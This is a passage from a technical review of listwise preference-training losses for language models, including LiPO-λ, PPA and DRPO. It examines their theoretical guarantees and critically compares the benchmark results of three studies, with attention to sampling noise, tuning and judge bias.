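Usunier and Calauzènes later showed, in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, that whenever a convex method is consistent with a metric, some form of regression is also consistent with it. For NDCG, this could mean training the scores to predict normalised gains. When no form of regression is consistent, any consistent surrogate has bad local minima for some data.

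These negative results cover every possible distribution of labels, including contradictory ones like those in the example. *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* argues that an earlier finding against pairwise methods may be inconclusive because it depends on the assumptions about the data. If each list has one fixed ranking, minimizing the ordinary DPO loss leaves no pairs in the wrong order.

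### How much a bound is worth

Another kind of guarantee says that NDCG can't fall below a value computed from the loss. Bruch proves one for a version of the single-softmax loss. The proof uses the fact that a response's rank is at most 1/p_i. Each response ahead of i adds 1 to its rank but at least 1 to the sum of exp(s_j − s_i), which equals 1/p_i. Since log2(1 + r) is never more than r for a whole-number rank, it follows that

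DCG ≥ Σ_i g_i p_i

Taking logarithms then leads to the cross-entropy loss.

The bound can be very loose. For A, B, C and D in the running example, the right-hand side is 0.593, while the DCG is 1.532. The right-hand side can never exceed the largest gain, which is 1, and even the reversed list has a DCG of 1.003. We therefore can't learn anything about the order of this list from the inequality. Bruch acknowledges that a bound isn't enough, since even a constant can be a bound, and so also considers consistency.

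Bruch also compares how well the losses should generalise to new data, using an upper limit on the total size of the pushes on a list. This limit is 2 for the softmax loss and K² for LambdaRank with an ordinary logistic function. The K² limit is far above typical values. In the running example it is 16, while the LiPO-λ pushes add up to less than 0.7.

### What LambdaLoss proves about lambda weights

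LambdaRank began as a rule for computing gradients, with no known loss behind it. *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) supplied a loss by treating the order of the list as a hidden variable. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for such problems, alternates between estimating the hidden variable and improving the model with that estimate held fixed. If the estimate is the current sorted order, the first step sorts the list and computes the lambda weights. The second step holds those weights constant and lowers the weighted pairwise loss, as LambdaRank does.

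They then asked which metric this loss bounds. The natural starting point is the amount of gain lost because responses aren't in first place:

cost = Σ_i g_i · (1 − d(r_i))

LambdaRank's loss instead bounds a larger quantity, in which each response pays separately for every response above it:

Σ_i g_i · Σ_{j above i} (d(r_j) − d(r_i))

In the running example, the cost is 0.529 and the larger quantity is 0.571 (both before dividing by the ideal DCG). The difference grows with the length of the list. At rank 8, a response with a gain of 1 adds 0.68 to the cost but 1.43 to the larger quantity. Wang and colleagues therefore call LambdaRank's loss a coarse upper bound.

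The loss also omits part of the bound. Of the 0.571, only 0.096 comes from the misordered pair A and B. The method treats the remaining 0.475 as a constant, although it depends on the current ranking and is 0.157 for the reversed list. The bound therefore justifies lowering the loss for a given ranking, but not comparing losses between rankings.

The convergence guarantee has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues compare their procedure to k-means clustering, where reassigning points to clusters can never raise the loss. But re-sorting a list can raise the lambda-weighted loss, as happens when A overtakes B in the running example. The usual proof for EM also requires the second step to account for how the scores affect the order, and LambdaRank's second step doesn't. Bruch raises the related objection that the proposed loss isn't differentiable. Still, NDCG leveled off during training in Wang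 and colleagues' experiments.

Earlier support for LambdaRank was empirical. In 2009, Donmez, Svore and Burges used statistical hypothesis tests to check whether it reached a local optimum of NDCG, a point where no small change to the model raises the metric. For a single list, almost every point meets this condition, because a small enough change leaves the order, and therefore NDCG, the same. The test is informative only over many lists, where even a small change to the model alters some of the orders. The evidence also applies only to the search rankers and data tested.

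Wang and colleagues also derived a tighter loss, whose pair weights depend on the distance between two ranks. Items at adjacent ranks get a discount weight of 0.369 anywhere in the list, whereas LambdaRank gives the pair at ranks 7 and 8 only 0.018. Here too, a closer match to the metric didn't by itself produce a better ranker. On the web-search dataset WEB30K, using LightGBM decision trees, the tighter loss reached an NDCG@5 of 50.08, below LambdaRank's 50.74, while a combination of the two losses reached 51.21. With LambdaRank's settings, the tighter loss badly overfitted, scoring 98.74 on its training data compared with 64.23 for LambdaRank.

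The derivation covers NDCG over whole lists. *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models* calls the original extension to NDCG@k an "unsound heuristic" and develops losses with a firmer basis.

### Biased gradients on long lists

The guarantees so far assume that training can compute the loss for a whole list. A recommender may have to rank thousands of items, which is too many to pass through a neural network at every step. Sampling some of the items reduces the computation but gives a biased gradient, as Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large-Scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning with Provable Convergence*.

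NDCG's discount is a curved function of rank, so an unbiased estimate of an item's rank gives a biased estimate of its discount. Suppose an item has rank 11 in a list of 1,001, and training compares it with a random 100 of the other 1,000. On average, the sample contains one of the ten items ahead of it, so multiplying the count by ten and adding one gives the correct rank on average. But about 35% of samples contain none of the ten, which makes the estimated rank and discount both 1. The estimated discount averages 0.51, although the true discount at rank 11 is 0.279. The slope of the discount, which enters the gradient, is also biased.

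Qiu and colleagues reduce the error with a running average. For each relevant item, their algorithm, SONG, stores a number u that estimates its soft rank divided by the length of the list. Each time the item comes up in training, SONG updates this number with the estimate ĝ from the new sample:

u_new = (1 − γ) · u_old + γ · ĝ

where γ is between 0 and 1. The gradient has two factors: the slope of the discount, which is a curved function of rank, and the gradient of the soft rank, which is an ordinary average over items. SONG computes the first from the stored number and the second from the current sample. Older estimates remain useful because the model changes little from one step to the next. The extra memory is one number per relevant item for each query.

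Under smoothness conditions, SONG needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to bring the typical size of the gradient below ε, the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex loss. Halving ε takes about 16 times as many steps. A 2025 extension, *Optimal Large-Scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning*, adds variance reduction, which makes the estimates less noisy. This improves the rate to 1/ε³, the best possible for smooth non-convex problems, so halving ε takes only about eight times as many steps.

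A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good ranking, because the gradient is also small on a plateau. Qiu and colleagues reduce this risk by warming up the model before training on NDCG and by comparing scores with a squared hinge function, which keeps growing as an item's score falls further below the other item's. The squared hinge also makes their surrogate a lower bound on NDCG.

Preference training mostly avoids the sampling problem. With four to eight responses per prompt, the model scores the whole list at every step, so every soft rank can be computed without sampling. Batches sample only prompts, and the objective is an average over prompts, so the gradient from a random batch is unbiased. The bias would return if training replaced each full list with a random subset of its responses.

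### Two claims about PPA

Zhao and colleagues make theoretical claims specifically for language models. They first claim that the model ranks the responses correctly when PPA's loss reaches its best value, whereas a DPO loss below log 2 doesn't guarantee the right order for lists of more than two responses.

The proof of the first half covers exact NDCG. PPA's smoothed loss doesn't reach its best value at finite scores, but a similar guarantee holds if Sinkhorn scaling is complete. In the running example, the wrong order with the highest NDCG swaps C and D and scores 0.986. Any NeuralNDCG value above 0.993, halfway between 0.986 and 1, guarantees the correct order.

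DPO also has such a threshold. If the total loss over a list's pairs is below log 2, every pair is in the right order, because every pair's loss is positive and a pair in the wrong order contributes more than log 2 on its own. An average loss below log 2 doesn't guarantee this. The misordered list of three that Zhao and colleagues use as their example has an average loss of 0.662, which is below log 2, but a total of 1.987 over its three pairs.

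To meet the condition on the total, eight responses with evenly spaced scores would need gaps of about 2.4 between neighbours, or 24 in log-ratio at β = 0.1. A model can rank the list correctly with much smaller gaps. But both losses guarantee the correct order when they are close enough to their best values, so the claimed contrast comes from comparing NDCG at its maximum with DPO at an intermediate value.

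The second claim is that training on NDCG corrects more of the reference model's mistakes than DPO does. A correction, or successful rank flip, occurs when the reference model gives the worse response a higher probability and the trained model gives the better one a higher probability. Let X be the reference model's log-probability for the better response minus that for the worse one, and let c be the change in this difference from training. A flip requires X < 0 and X + c > 0.

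Zhao and colleagues assume that X and c are independent and normally distributed, X with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and c with mean m and standard deviation v. They also assume that NDCG training has a smaller m and a smaller v than DPO, but a larger ratio m/v. They justify this by describing DPO as maximising the average score difference and NDCG as maximising the share of pairs in the right order. But DPO's gradient fades once a pair is in the right order, so DPO doesn't simply maximise the average difference. The key inequality is therefore an assumption about the result of training and isn't derived from either loss.

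Even with that assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow. Given X, the chance of a flip is Φ((X + m)/v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proof assumes that a larger m/v and a smaller v both raise this chance. But X is negative for every pair that needs a flip, so a smaller v makes X/v more negative and can lower the chance.

| Case, with σ = 1 | Mean change m | Standard deviation v | Share of wrong pairs flipped |
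|---|---|---|---|
| Small, steady changes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Large, variable changes | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| Large, steady changes | 1 | 0.5 | 63% |

The first two cases have the same m/v, which the assumptions allow, but the supposedly less effective method flips more than six times as many pairs. Small changes can't overcome a large deficit in the reference model, even if they reliably point in the right direction. In the last two rows, the average change is 1 and the steadier changes flip more pairs. This doesn't hold for every average. When the average change is 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 flips 28% of wrong pairs, while a standard deviation of 0.1 flips 9%. Zhao and colleagues also assume that NDCG training moves pairs less than DPO does, which makes flips even rarer. Their counts of flips in trained models are better evidence than this proof.

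NDCG can be perfect without any flips. PPA ranks responses by how much more probable they have become relative to the reference model, whereas a flip depends on their actual probabilities. If the better response starts 5 behind the worse one in log-probability and training narrows the gap to 4, the better response gets the higher score and the pair is correctly ordered under NDCG, but the worse response is still e⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

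## Head-to-head comparisons of the losses

Consistency proofs are of little help in predicting which loss will train the best model on a few tens of thousands of lists. Three studies compared losses by training the same models on the same lists. Liu and colleagues introduced LiPO-λ, Zhao and colleagues introduced PPA, and Zhou and colleagues introduced DRPO, and each group found its own method best.

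| | Liu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | T5, 770 million and 11 billion parameters | Qwen2-0.5B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen1.5-0.5B and 1.8B, Mistral-7B |
| Prompts | Reddit TL;DR, AnthropicHH, OpenAssistant | UltraFeedback | AnthropicHH, UltraFeedback |
| Responses per prompt | 8 (OpenAssistant: 3) | 8 | 8 (UltraFeedback: 4) |
| Labels | T5 reward model (OpenAssistant: people) | ArmoRM | DeBERTa reward model (UltraFeedback: GPT-4) |
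| Judges | The same reward model, PaLM 2, people | ArmoRM, a pair-preference model, GPT-4 Turbo, people | The same DeBERTa model, GPT-4 |
| Stated uncertainty | 95% intervals on most automated results | None | Unexplained ± figures on AnthropicHH |

Win rates from different studies aren't comparable because the studies use different opponents. Liu and colleagues compare the trained model's answers with the reference answers in the dataset, Zhao and colleagues mostly with those of the fine-tuned model that training started from, and Zhou and colleagues with both. The order of the methods and the gaps between them can still be roughly compared across studies.

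Every study uses the reward model that labelled the training lists as one of its judges. A loss that fits those labels more closely scores higher with that judge, even where the labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues' reward model matched human preferences on 73.2% of held-out summary comparisons and 69.8% of dialogue comparisons. They also used it to choose which checkpoint to keep from each run.

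### Lambda weights against equal weights

Liu and colleagues' main results are for the smaller T5 model. The table gives win rates in percent, with 95% intervals between ±0.6 and ±1.3.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogues, reward model | Dialogues, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 49.43 | 39.94 | 57.55 | 21.97 |
| Logistic, one response at a time | 64.14 | 49.28 | 71.35 | 25.72 |
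| Single softmax | 75.40 | 58.60 | 73.21 | 28.87 |
| Hinge, all pairs (SLiC) | 87.23 | 67.16 | 89.68 | 42.07 |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| ListMLE | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

The first two losses fit each score to its own label and never compare responses. The labels average one half, which under squared error is also the average target score. At β = 0.05, a score of one half means that a response has become e^10 times as probable as under the reference model, so squared error pushes up the probability of nearly every response. The logistic version has a target score of zero for a label of one half, so it raises the better responses and lowers the worse ones. That may be why it does about 15 points better on summaries, as judged by the reward model.

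SLiC (2023) uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)) for each pair in which i has the higher label. The gradient with respect to the scores is constant until the better response leads by 1, and zero after that. On summaries, PaLM 2's judgments show no clear difference between SLiC and DPO or ListMLE.

LiPO-λ leads in every column. According to the reward model, its lead over all-pairs DPO exceeds the combined uncertainty of the two figures on both tasks. According to PaLM 2, the lead exceeds that uncertainty on dialogues, but the 1.2-point lead on summaries is within it.

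The two judges also give different win rates against the reference answers. On dialogues, the LiPO-λ model wins 92.6% of comparisons according to the reward model, but only 47.9% according to PaLM 2. Liu and colleagues added PaLM 2 because training can raise a model's score from the reward model without improving its answers, and the size of the gap suggests that this happened to some extent with every loss.

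With the 11-billion-parameter T5, the reward model scores all three methods tested (DPO, ListMLE and LiPO-λ) above 95%, which leaves little room for differences. On summaries, PaLM 2 scores LiPO-λ at 83.79% and DPO at 82.38%. On dialogues, it scores LiPO-λ at 69.81% and the runner-up, ListMLE, at 68.84%. Only the lead on summaries is larger than the combined uncertainty, and only slightly.

On OpenAssistant, where people supplied the rankings, LiPO-λ won 27.10% of comparisons, DPO 25.48% and ListMLE 23.54%. The test had 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is two and a half prompts, counting a tie as half. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this result is no evidence about which loss is better.

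The other two studies used LiPO-λ as a baseline, so they had no stake in its success. On AnthropicHH, Zhou and colleagues found it clearly ahead of all-pairs DPO. Their reward model scored LiPO-λ's answers above those in the dataset 53.7% of the time with the 0.5B model, against 45.7% for DPO, and 73.6% against 67.0% with the 1.8B model. Zhao and colleagues got a mixed result across three language models. LiPO-λ was behind all-pairs DPO on all three by 0.2 to 1.5 points according to their pair-preference model, but ahead on all three by 0.7 to 3.3 points according to GPT-4 Turbo.

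Differences in the labels may explain part of this. Zhou and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, used labels based on average win probabilities, while Zhao and colleagues used raw ArmoRM scores. The spread of a reward model's scores changes the effect of the lambda weight. Nobody has tested LiPO-λ with both kinds of label on the same lists.

### PPA's lead and the noise

Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods using Qwen2-0.5B. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval and the 80 in MT-Bench, a set of conversation tests. All figures are win rates (%) against the fine-tuned model.

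| Loss | Pair-preference model | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 60.75 | 56.86 | 57.95 | 52.81 | 57.09 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 60.32 | 58.33 | 58.74 | 55.00 | 58.10 |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.82 | 60.54 | 57.23 | 53.13 | 58.68 |
| RankNet | 62.27 | 59.04 | 58.94 | 54.26 | 58.63 |
| SLiC | 63.31 | 60.70 | 61.00 | 53.75 | 59.69 |
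| LiPO-λ | 62.30 | 59.04 | 58.72 | 55.31 | 58.84 |
| ListMLE | 63.03 | 59.76 | 57.05 | 53.13 | 58.24 |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.46 | 58.59 | 58.16 | 55.94 | 59.33 |
| PPA | 64.25 | 61.36 | 61.64 | 53.44 | 60.17 |

One of the table's averages is wrong. ApproxNDCG's is printed as 59.33, but the mean of its four figures is 58.54, which moves it from third place to sixth. Zhao and colleagues write in the caption that both PPA and ApproxNDCG outperform existing baselines, but even ApproxNDCG's printed average is below SLiC's.

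PPA has the highest average, but its 0.48-point lead over SLiC is smaller than the sampling error alone. The standard error is about one point for the reward models' win rates, 1.7 for AlpacaEval and up to 5.6 for MT-Bench, where the nine methods' scores span only 3.1 points. MT-Bench makes up a quarter of the average and accounts for most of its sampling error.

The list-size experiments happen to show how much two runs with the same loss can differ. ListMLE and DPO are identical with two responses, yet the ListMLE run scored 60.14% with the pair-preference model and the DPO run scored 60.75%. This 0.61-point gap is larger than PPA's 0.43-point lead over all-pairs DPO in the main table, measured by the same judge. The training settings list a single random seed, which suggests that both runs used it. If so, changing the seed could well produce a larger difference.

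RankNet may be a second check of this kind. It originally used the same loss as all-pairs DPO, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how their versions of the two differ. Their results differ by up to 1.7 points with Qwen2-0.5B and by more than four points on AlpacaEval with Mistral-7B. Either some unreported detail matters a lot or the noise is larger than most of the differences between losses.

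| Loss | Mistral, pair-preference | Mistral, ArmoRM | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Llama, pair-preference | Llama, ArmoRM | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 85.34 | 83.31 | 82.79 | 72.96 | 74.39 | 59.64 | 61.64 |
| RankNet | 85.61 | 84.22 | 86.94 | – | – | – | – |
| SLiC | 84.12 | 83.46 | 83.27 | 72.84 | 75.04 | 60.20 | 59.17 |
| LiPO-λ | 85.11 | 82.52 | 86.13 | 71.80 | 72.74 | 60.38 | 59.69 |
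| ListMLE | 83.79 | 83.61 | 83.46 | 72.46 | 74.77 | 59.83 | 55.18 |
| ApproxNDCG | 82.04 | 74.64 | 85.80 | – | – | – | – |
| PPA | 84.98 | 83.05 | 87.54 | 74.34 | 75.58 | 61.32 | 60.17 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, PPA scores highest on three of four measures, by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and trails all-pairs DPO by 1.5 points on Arena-Hard. With Mistral-7B, it ranks fourth and fifth on the two reward-model measures and first on AlpacaEval. Zhao and colleagues rank it first with an average of 80.85, against 80.71 for LiPO-λ, but that average includes MT-Bench, for which RankNet has no result. On the three measures in the table, RankNet averages 85.6 and PPA 85.2.

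### Settings that change the order

The Mistral comparison looked much better for PPA before Zhao and colleagues tuned β. At β = 0.1, PPA led LiPO-λ by 2.3 points with the pair-preference model and had the best ArmoRM result by about the same margin. At β = 0.05, nearly every method improved and the others caught up with PPA. The order also changed with β for Qwen2-0.5B. PPA led at 0.05 and 0.1, all-pairs DPO at 0.01, and single-pair DPO at 0.5. Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues compared losses at only one β, so their results could favour whichever loss suits that value.

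The tuning also favored the smoothed metrics. ApproxNDCG and PPA each had a steepness or temperature to set in addition to β, and Zhao and colleagues chose these settings using the same win rates they report.

List length also affects how the losses rank. Zhao and colleagues state that PPA consistently outperforms the other methods on lists of more than four responses, across different values of β. The win rates in their appendix, measured with the pair-preference model, are less consistent.

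| Loss | K = 2, β = 0.1 | K = 4, β = 0.1 | K = 6, β = 0.1 | K = 8, β = 0.1 | K = 6, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 60.75 | 63.26 | 63.03 | 63.82 | 62.83 |
| SLiC | 63.44 | 63.79 | 63.64 | 62.68 | 62.01 |
| LiPO-λ | 60.85 | 61.10 | 62.09 | 62.30 | 62.02 |
| ListMLE | 60.14 | 63.57 | 62.78 | 63.03 | 61.18 |
| ApproxNDCG | 59.73 | 59.65 | 60.70 | 61.46 | 59.53 |
| PPA | 61.94 | 62.91 | 64.02 | 64.25 | 61.08 |

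PPA leads on lists of six and eight at β = 0.1. But at β = 0.05, it ranks fifth of six methods on lists of six, although it still ranks first there by ArmoRM score. On lists of four, SLiC, ListMLE and all-pairs DPO beat it.

GPT-4's preferences may partly reflect the length of the answers. Zhao and colleagues report average answer lengths on AlpacaEval but don't say which model they are for. Single-pair DPO averages 877; SLiC, ListMLE and all-pairs DPO average between 1,023 and 1,054; and PPA, LiPO-λ, ApproxNDCG and DPO that pairs the best response with each of the others average between 1,096 and 1,284. With Mistral-7B, the AlpacaEval win rate rises with length across these three groups, from 74.8% to about 83% to between 85.8% and 87.5%. The pattern is much weaker with Qwen2-0.5B, where SLiC does well with fairly short answers. AlpacaEval 2 can correct for length, but Zhao and colleagues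 used the uncorrected win rate.

### A new loss or a new score

Zhou and colleagues report the largest lead of the three studies. They built each list from the two original AnthropicHH responses and six written by a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model. The table gives win rates (%) against the response people preferred in the dataset.

| Method | 0.5B, GPT-4 | 0.5B, reward model | 1.8B, GPT-4 | 1.8B, reward model |
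|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 28.26 ± 3.40 | 34.96 | 47.60 ± 3.30 | 57.62 |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.90 ± 1.04 | 45.70 | 56.15 ± 1.64 | 66.99 |
| ListMLE | 35.65 ± 6.59 | 46.88 | 55.09 ± 4.69 | 63.67 |
| PRO | 28.37 ± 3.34 | 34.57 | 37.59 ± 4.91 | 45.12 |
| LiPO-λ | 35.59 ± 4.28 | 53.71 | 62.95 ± 2.58 | 73.63 |
| Single softmax | 26.81 ± 3.85 | 36.13 | 42.74 ± 3.31 | 49.80 |
| NeuralSort | 26.40 ± 4.30 | 35.35 | 39.94 ± 1.56 | 42.77 |
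| PiRank | 26.08 ± 2.61 | 38.87 | 50.71 ± 2.39 | 56.64 |
| Fast Soft Sort | 37.58 ± 5.72 | 51.95 | 61.90 ± 7.68 | 71.87 |
| Sorting network | 28.97 ± 1.46 | 44.53 | 49.39 ± 2.55 | 64.06 |
| DRPO | 42.80 ± 5.01 | 58.40 | 69.08 ± 3.33 | 82.61 |

PiRank applies an NDCG loss to NeuralSort's matrix, and Fast Soft Sort is another smooth sorting method. With GPT-4 as the judge, DRPO leads Fast Soft Sort by 5.2 points with the smaller model and 7.2 with the larger one. Both leads are smaller than the combined ± figures, which Zhou and colleagues don't define. The results are clearer with the reward model as the judge, especially for the 1.8B model, where DRPO leads LiPO-λ by 9 points and the ± figures are 0.64 and 2.84.

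Part of this lead comes from DRPO's score, the Adaptive Rank Policy Score. When DRPO used the usual score instead, the 0.5B model's win rates were 38.3% as judged by GPT-4 and 53.9% as judged by the reward model, about the same as LiPO-λ's 35.6% and 53.7%.

The new score also helps other losses. With the 0.5B model, it raised PiRank from 26.08% to 42.35% according to GPT-4, half a point short of DRPO. That 16-point gain is larger than the gap between the worst and best losses that use the usual score, which range from 26.1% to 38.3%. With the 1.8B model, PiRank rose by a similar amount, from 50.7% to 66.6%. Fast Soft Sort gained only 3 to 4 points, and DPO on lists of two gained 1 to 3. DRPO keeps some advantage over these improved versions with the larger model, reaching 82.6% according to the reward model, against 77.9% for Fast Soft Sort with the new score. The most useful comparison is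 missing, because Zhou and colleagues didn't try the new score with LiPO-λ, the strongest of the established methods.

PRO and ListMLE differ mainly in their score, so the gap between their results is further evidence that the score matters. In this table, they are 7 points apart with the smaller model and 17.5 with the larger one, as judged by GPT-4. PRO's supervised term may explain some of that gap, but it is much larger than the gap between ListMLE and all-pairs DPO, which are different losses with the same score. PRO also leaves out the reference model, as the Adaptive Rank Policy Score does, so its low results show that this omission isn't what makes the Adaptive Rank Policy Score work. The rank margin and the running average are more likely reasons.

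The differences were smaller on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B and four responses per prompt. The table gives win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 and scores out of ten on MT-Bench.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 12.8 | 7.4 |
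| LiPO-λ | 25.3 | 18.9 | 7.4 |
| DRPO | 26.5 | 19.6 | 7.3 |

DRPO leads LiPO-λ by 1.2 and 0.7 points on a benchmark of 805 prompts, where the standard error of the uncorrected rate is about 1.4 points. Zhou and colleagues took the figures for ORPO and R-DPO, two other variants of pairwise training, from published results, so differences in training set-up could explain part of the gap to those two methods. In a separate test with Qwen-VL-Chat, which also reads images, DRPO beat LiPO-λ by 1.6 points on MM-Bench and 1.4 on MM-Vet, again with no stated uncertainty.

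### Why NeuralSort loses in one study and wins in another

NeuralSort is near the bottom of the AnthropicHH table, yet PPA, which is built on NeuralSort, has the best average in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The two uses of NeuralSort may differ in the loss applied to the sorted matrix, Sinkhorn scaling and temperature.

The loss explains some of the difference. The sorting-network row has the same figures as an ablation that Zhou and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on the matrix, so it doesn't use NDCG. They probably trained the NeuralSort baseline the same way, though they don't say so. PiRank does use NDCG. This makes no difference with the 0.5B model, according to GPT-4, but adds 11 points with the 1.8B model, which still leaves PiRank 5 points behind all-pairs DPO.

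Sinkhorn scaling, which PiRank lacks, explains more of the gap. The closest equivalent to PiRank in the other study is PPA without this scaling. Both studies report win rates against the fine-tuned model, judged by a reward model, so their gaps can be compared for the half-billion-parameter models.

| Study | DPO, all pairs | NDCG on unscaled NeuralSort | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 63.82 | 57.32 | 6.5 |
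| Zhou and colleagues | 69.72 | 62.50 | 7.2 |

The close agreement is partly luck, because the data, the judges and perhaps the temperatures differ. But unscaled NeuralSort performs well below all-pairs DPO in both studies, and with scaling it matches all-pairs DPO in the only study that tested this. On this evidence, the two studies' findings on NeuralSort are broadly consistent.

The Adaptive Rank Policy Score also fixed PiRank's poor results, without scaling. One possible reason is that it starts the responses at different scores. The usual score starts them all tied, and from a tie the unscaled metric can fall when the best response moves ahead. The new score also changes the size of the score differences, which in effect changes the temperature. Zhou and colleagues don't report a temperature for NeuralSort or PiRank. In the temperature sweep for PPA, a poor setting lowered results by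 five to six points, so an untuned baseline could look almost as bad as an unscaled one.

### What human raters preferred

Liu and colleagues showed people three answers at once, one from each method, in random order. Three people judged each set, and the majority vote decided the winner. The table gives the percentage of sets each method won.

| Task and model | DPO, all pairs | ListMLE | LiPO-λ | No clear winner |
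|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, smaller T5 | 19 | 16 | 40 | 25 |
| Dialogues, smaller T5 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 33 |
| Summaries, larger T5 | 25 | 19 | 27 | 29 |

The first row is the strongest human evidence for any of these losses. Fifty raters completed a median of 24.5 tasks each, which would make roughly 400 documents if the average was close to the median. With that many documents, a 21-point lead is more than five standard errors. The same two models had differed by only 1.2 points in PaLM 2's evaluation, but it compared each model with the reference summaries instead of comparing the two directly.

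With the larger model, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO on summaries shrinks to 2 points, too small a difference to mean much in a study of this size. Raters also graded each answer from 1 to 5, and LiPO-λ's average lead on that scale fell from 0.17 with the smaller model (3.80 against 3.63) to 0.04 with the larger one (3.90 against 3.86). Perhaps the larger model learns well enough from equally weighted pairs. These results give no reason to expect LiPO-λ's advantage with the smaller model to carry over to models of current size.

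Zhao and colleagues had 20 people judge 15 pairs of answers each, giving 300 judgements across three match-ups, or about 100 per match-up if split evenly. PPA's answers won 68% of the time against the fine-tuned model, 55% against DPO and 54% against LiPO-λ. With 100 judgements, the standard error is 5 points, so only the first result is distinguishable from 50%. Distinguishing a true rate of 55% from 50% would take nearly 400 judgements, and 54% would take about 600. Each pair had only one rater, so the test can't measure how often two people would have agreed.

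The automated judges' results in the same match-ups support PPA somewhat more strongly. PPA beat DPO in 55.4% of comparisons with the pair-preference model and 59.6% on AlpacaEval, and LiPO-λ in 54.5% and 51.7%. If the pair-preference model evaluated all 1,968 test prompts, its results are about four to five standard errors above 50%. Comparing two trained models directly is more sensitive than comparing each with a weak opponent that both usually beat. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about Mistral-7B, where PPA produced fewer poor answers and did better in direct comparisons than its win rate against the fine-tuned model would suggest. A different random seed could still change such results, however many prompts the judge evaluates.

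### How much the longer list contributes

Training on eight responses instead of two helps most losses, including those that aren't computed over the whole list. With Qwen2-0.5B, the pair-preference win rate rises by 3.1 points for all-pairs DPO, 2.9 for ListMLE and 2.3 for PPA. On lists of eight, the best and worst of the six losses are 2.8 points apart at the same β, so list length and the choice of loss matter about equally for this model.

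Using the full list of responses mattered far more with Mistral-7B. DPO on the best and worst response reached 71.9% at its best β, while every method that used all eight responses reached between 82.0% and 85.6%. DPO reached 84.4% with only the seven pairs that contain the best response, close to the 85.3% it reached with all 28 pairs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the number of responses matters, not the number of pairs.

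Zhou and colleagues found that longer lists and a different loss both helped. Going from two responses to eight raised all-pairs DPO from 28.7% to 33.9% with the 0.5B model and from 49.3% to 56.2% with the 1.8B model, as judged by GPT-4. With the larger model, replacing DPO with LiPO-λ on the longer lists added another 6.8 points, about as much as lengthening the lists had. They also report that listwise methods beat DPO even with lists of two, which they see as an advantage of the listwise approach. But ListMLE is the same loss as DPO at that length, so its lead must come from the data, the settings or chance.

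SLiC is an exception. In the Qwen2-0.5B experiments at β = 0.1, it scored 63.44% with two responses and 62.68% with eight. Trained on only the best and worst response of each list, it scored within a point of PPA trained on all eight, and training took less than half the time. The difference was larger when ArmoRM scored the responses, with SLiC at 59.07% and PPA at 61.36%.

None of these experiments separates the effect of longer lists from the effect of more data. In one pass over the prompts, a model trained on eight responses per prompt processes four times as much text as a model trained on two. A fairer test would train the pairwise model on four times as many prompts, or on a different pair from the same list in each of four passes. Some of the benefit these studies attribute to lists may come from more training.

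### Independent comparisons

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a comparison of LiPO-λ, ApproxNDCG, PPA and DRPO on the same lists. The newest language model in the three studies is Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024.

The closest paper is *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026), which is about hiding individual raters' rankings in published data. To measure how much the privacy protection hurts performance, it trains Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B without protection on the lists that Zhao and colleagues built, using PPA, SLiC and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. PPA is the only NDCG loss among them, and it was chosen over LiPO-λ based on Zhao and colleagues' results. The experiment can therefore check PPA against SLiC but can't show which NDCG surrogate is best.

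*RLPO* (2026) uses DPO, PRO and LiPO-λ as baselines, but its task is ranking product reviews by usefulness rather than writing answers. Wu and colleagues study wrong labels in the ListMLE setting, not how to approximate NDCG.

Outside groups have tested LiPO-λ more than any other loss. Zhao and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and, for mathematics, Liao and colleagues all trained with it or a close variant. No published experiment compares PPA and DRPO, the two methods that use a smooth approximation of sorting. Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralSort without the scaling that PPA needs, and Zhao and colleagues left DRPO out of their baselines.

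## From a correct ranking to better answers

These losses all train a model to put given responses in the right order, but a model can get better at this without generating better responses.

### Ranking accuracy after preference training

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training teaches models to rank responses correctly. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. They sampled 1,000 examples from each of several public datasets and found that most preference-trained models scored below 60%. The starting models also did poorly, and fine-tuning them on the preferred responses hardly helped.

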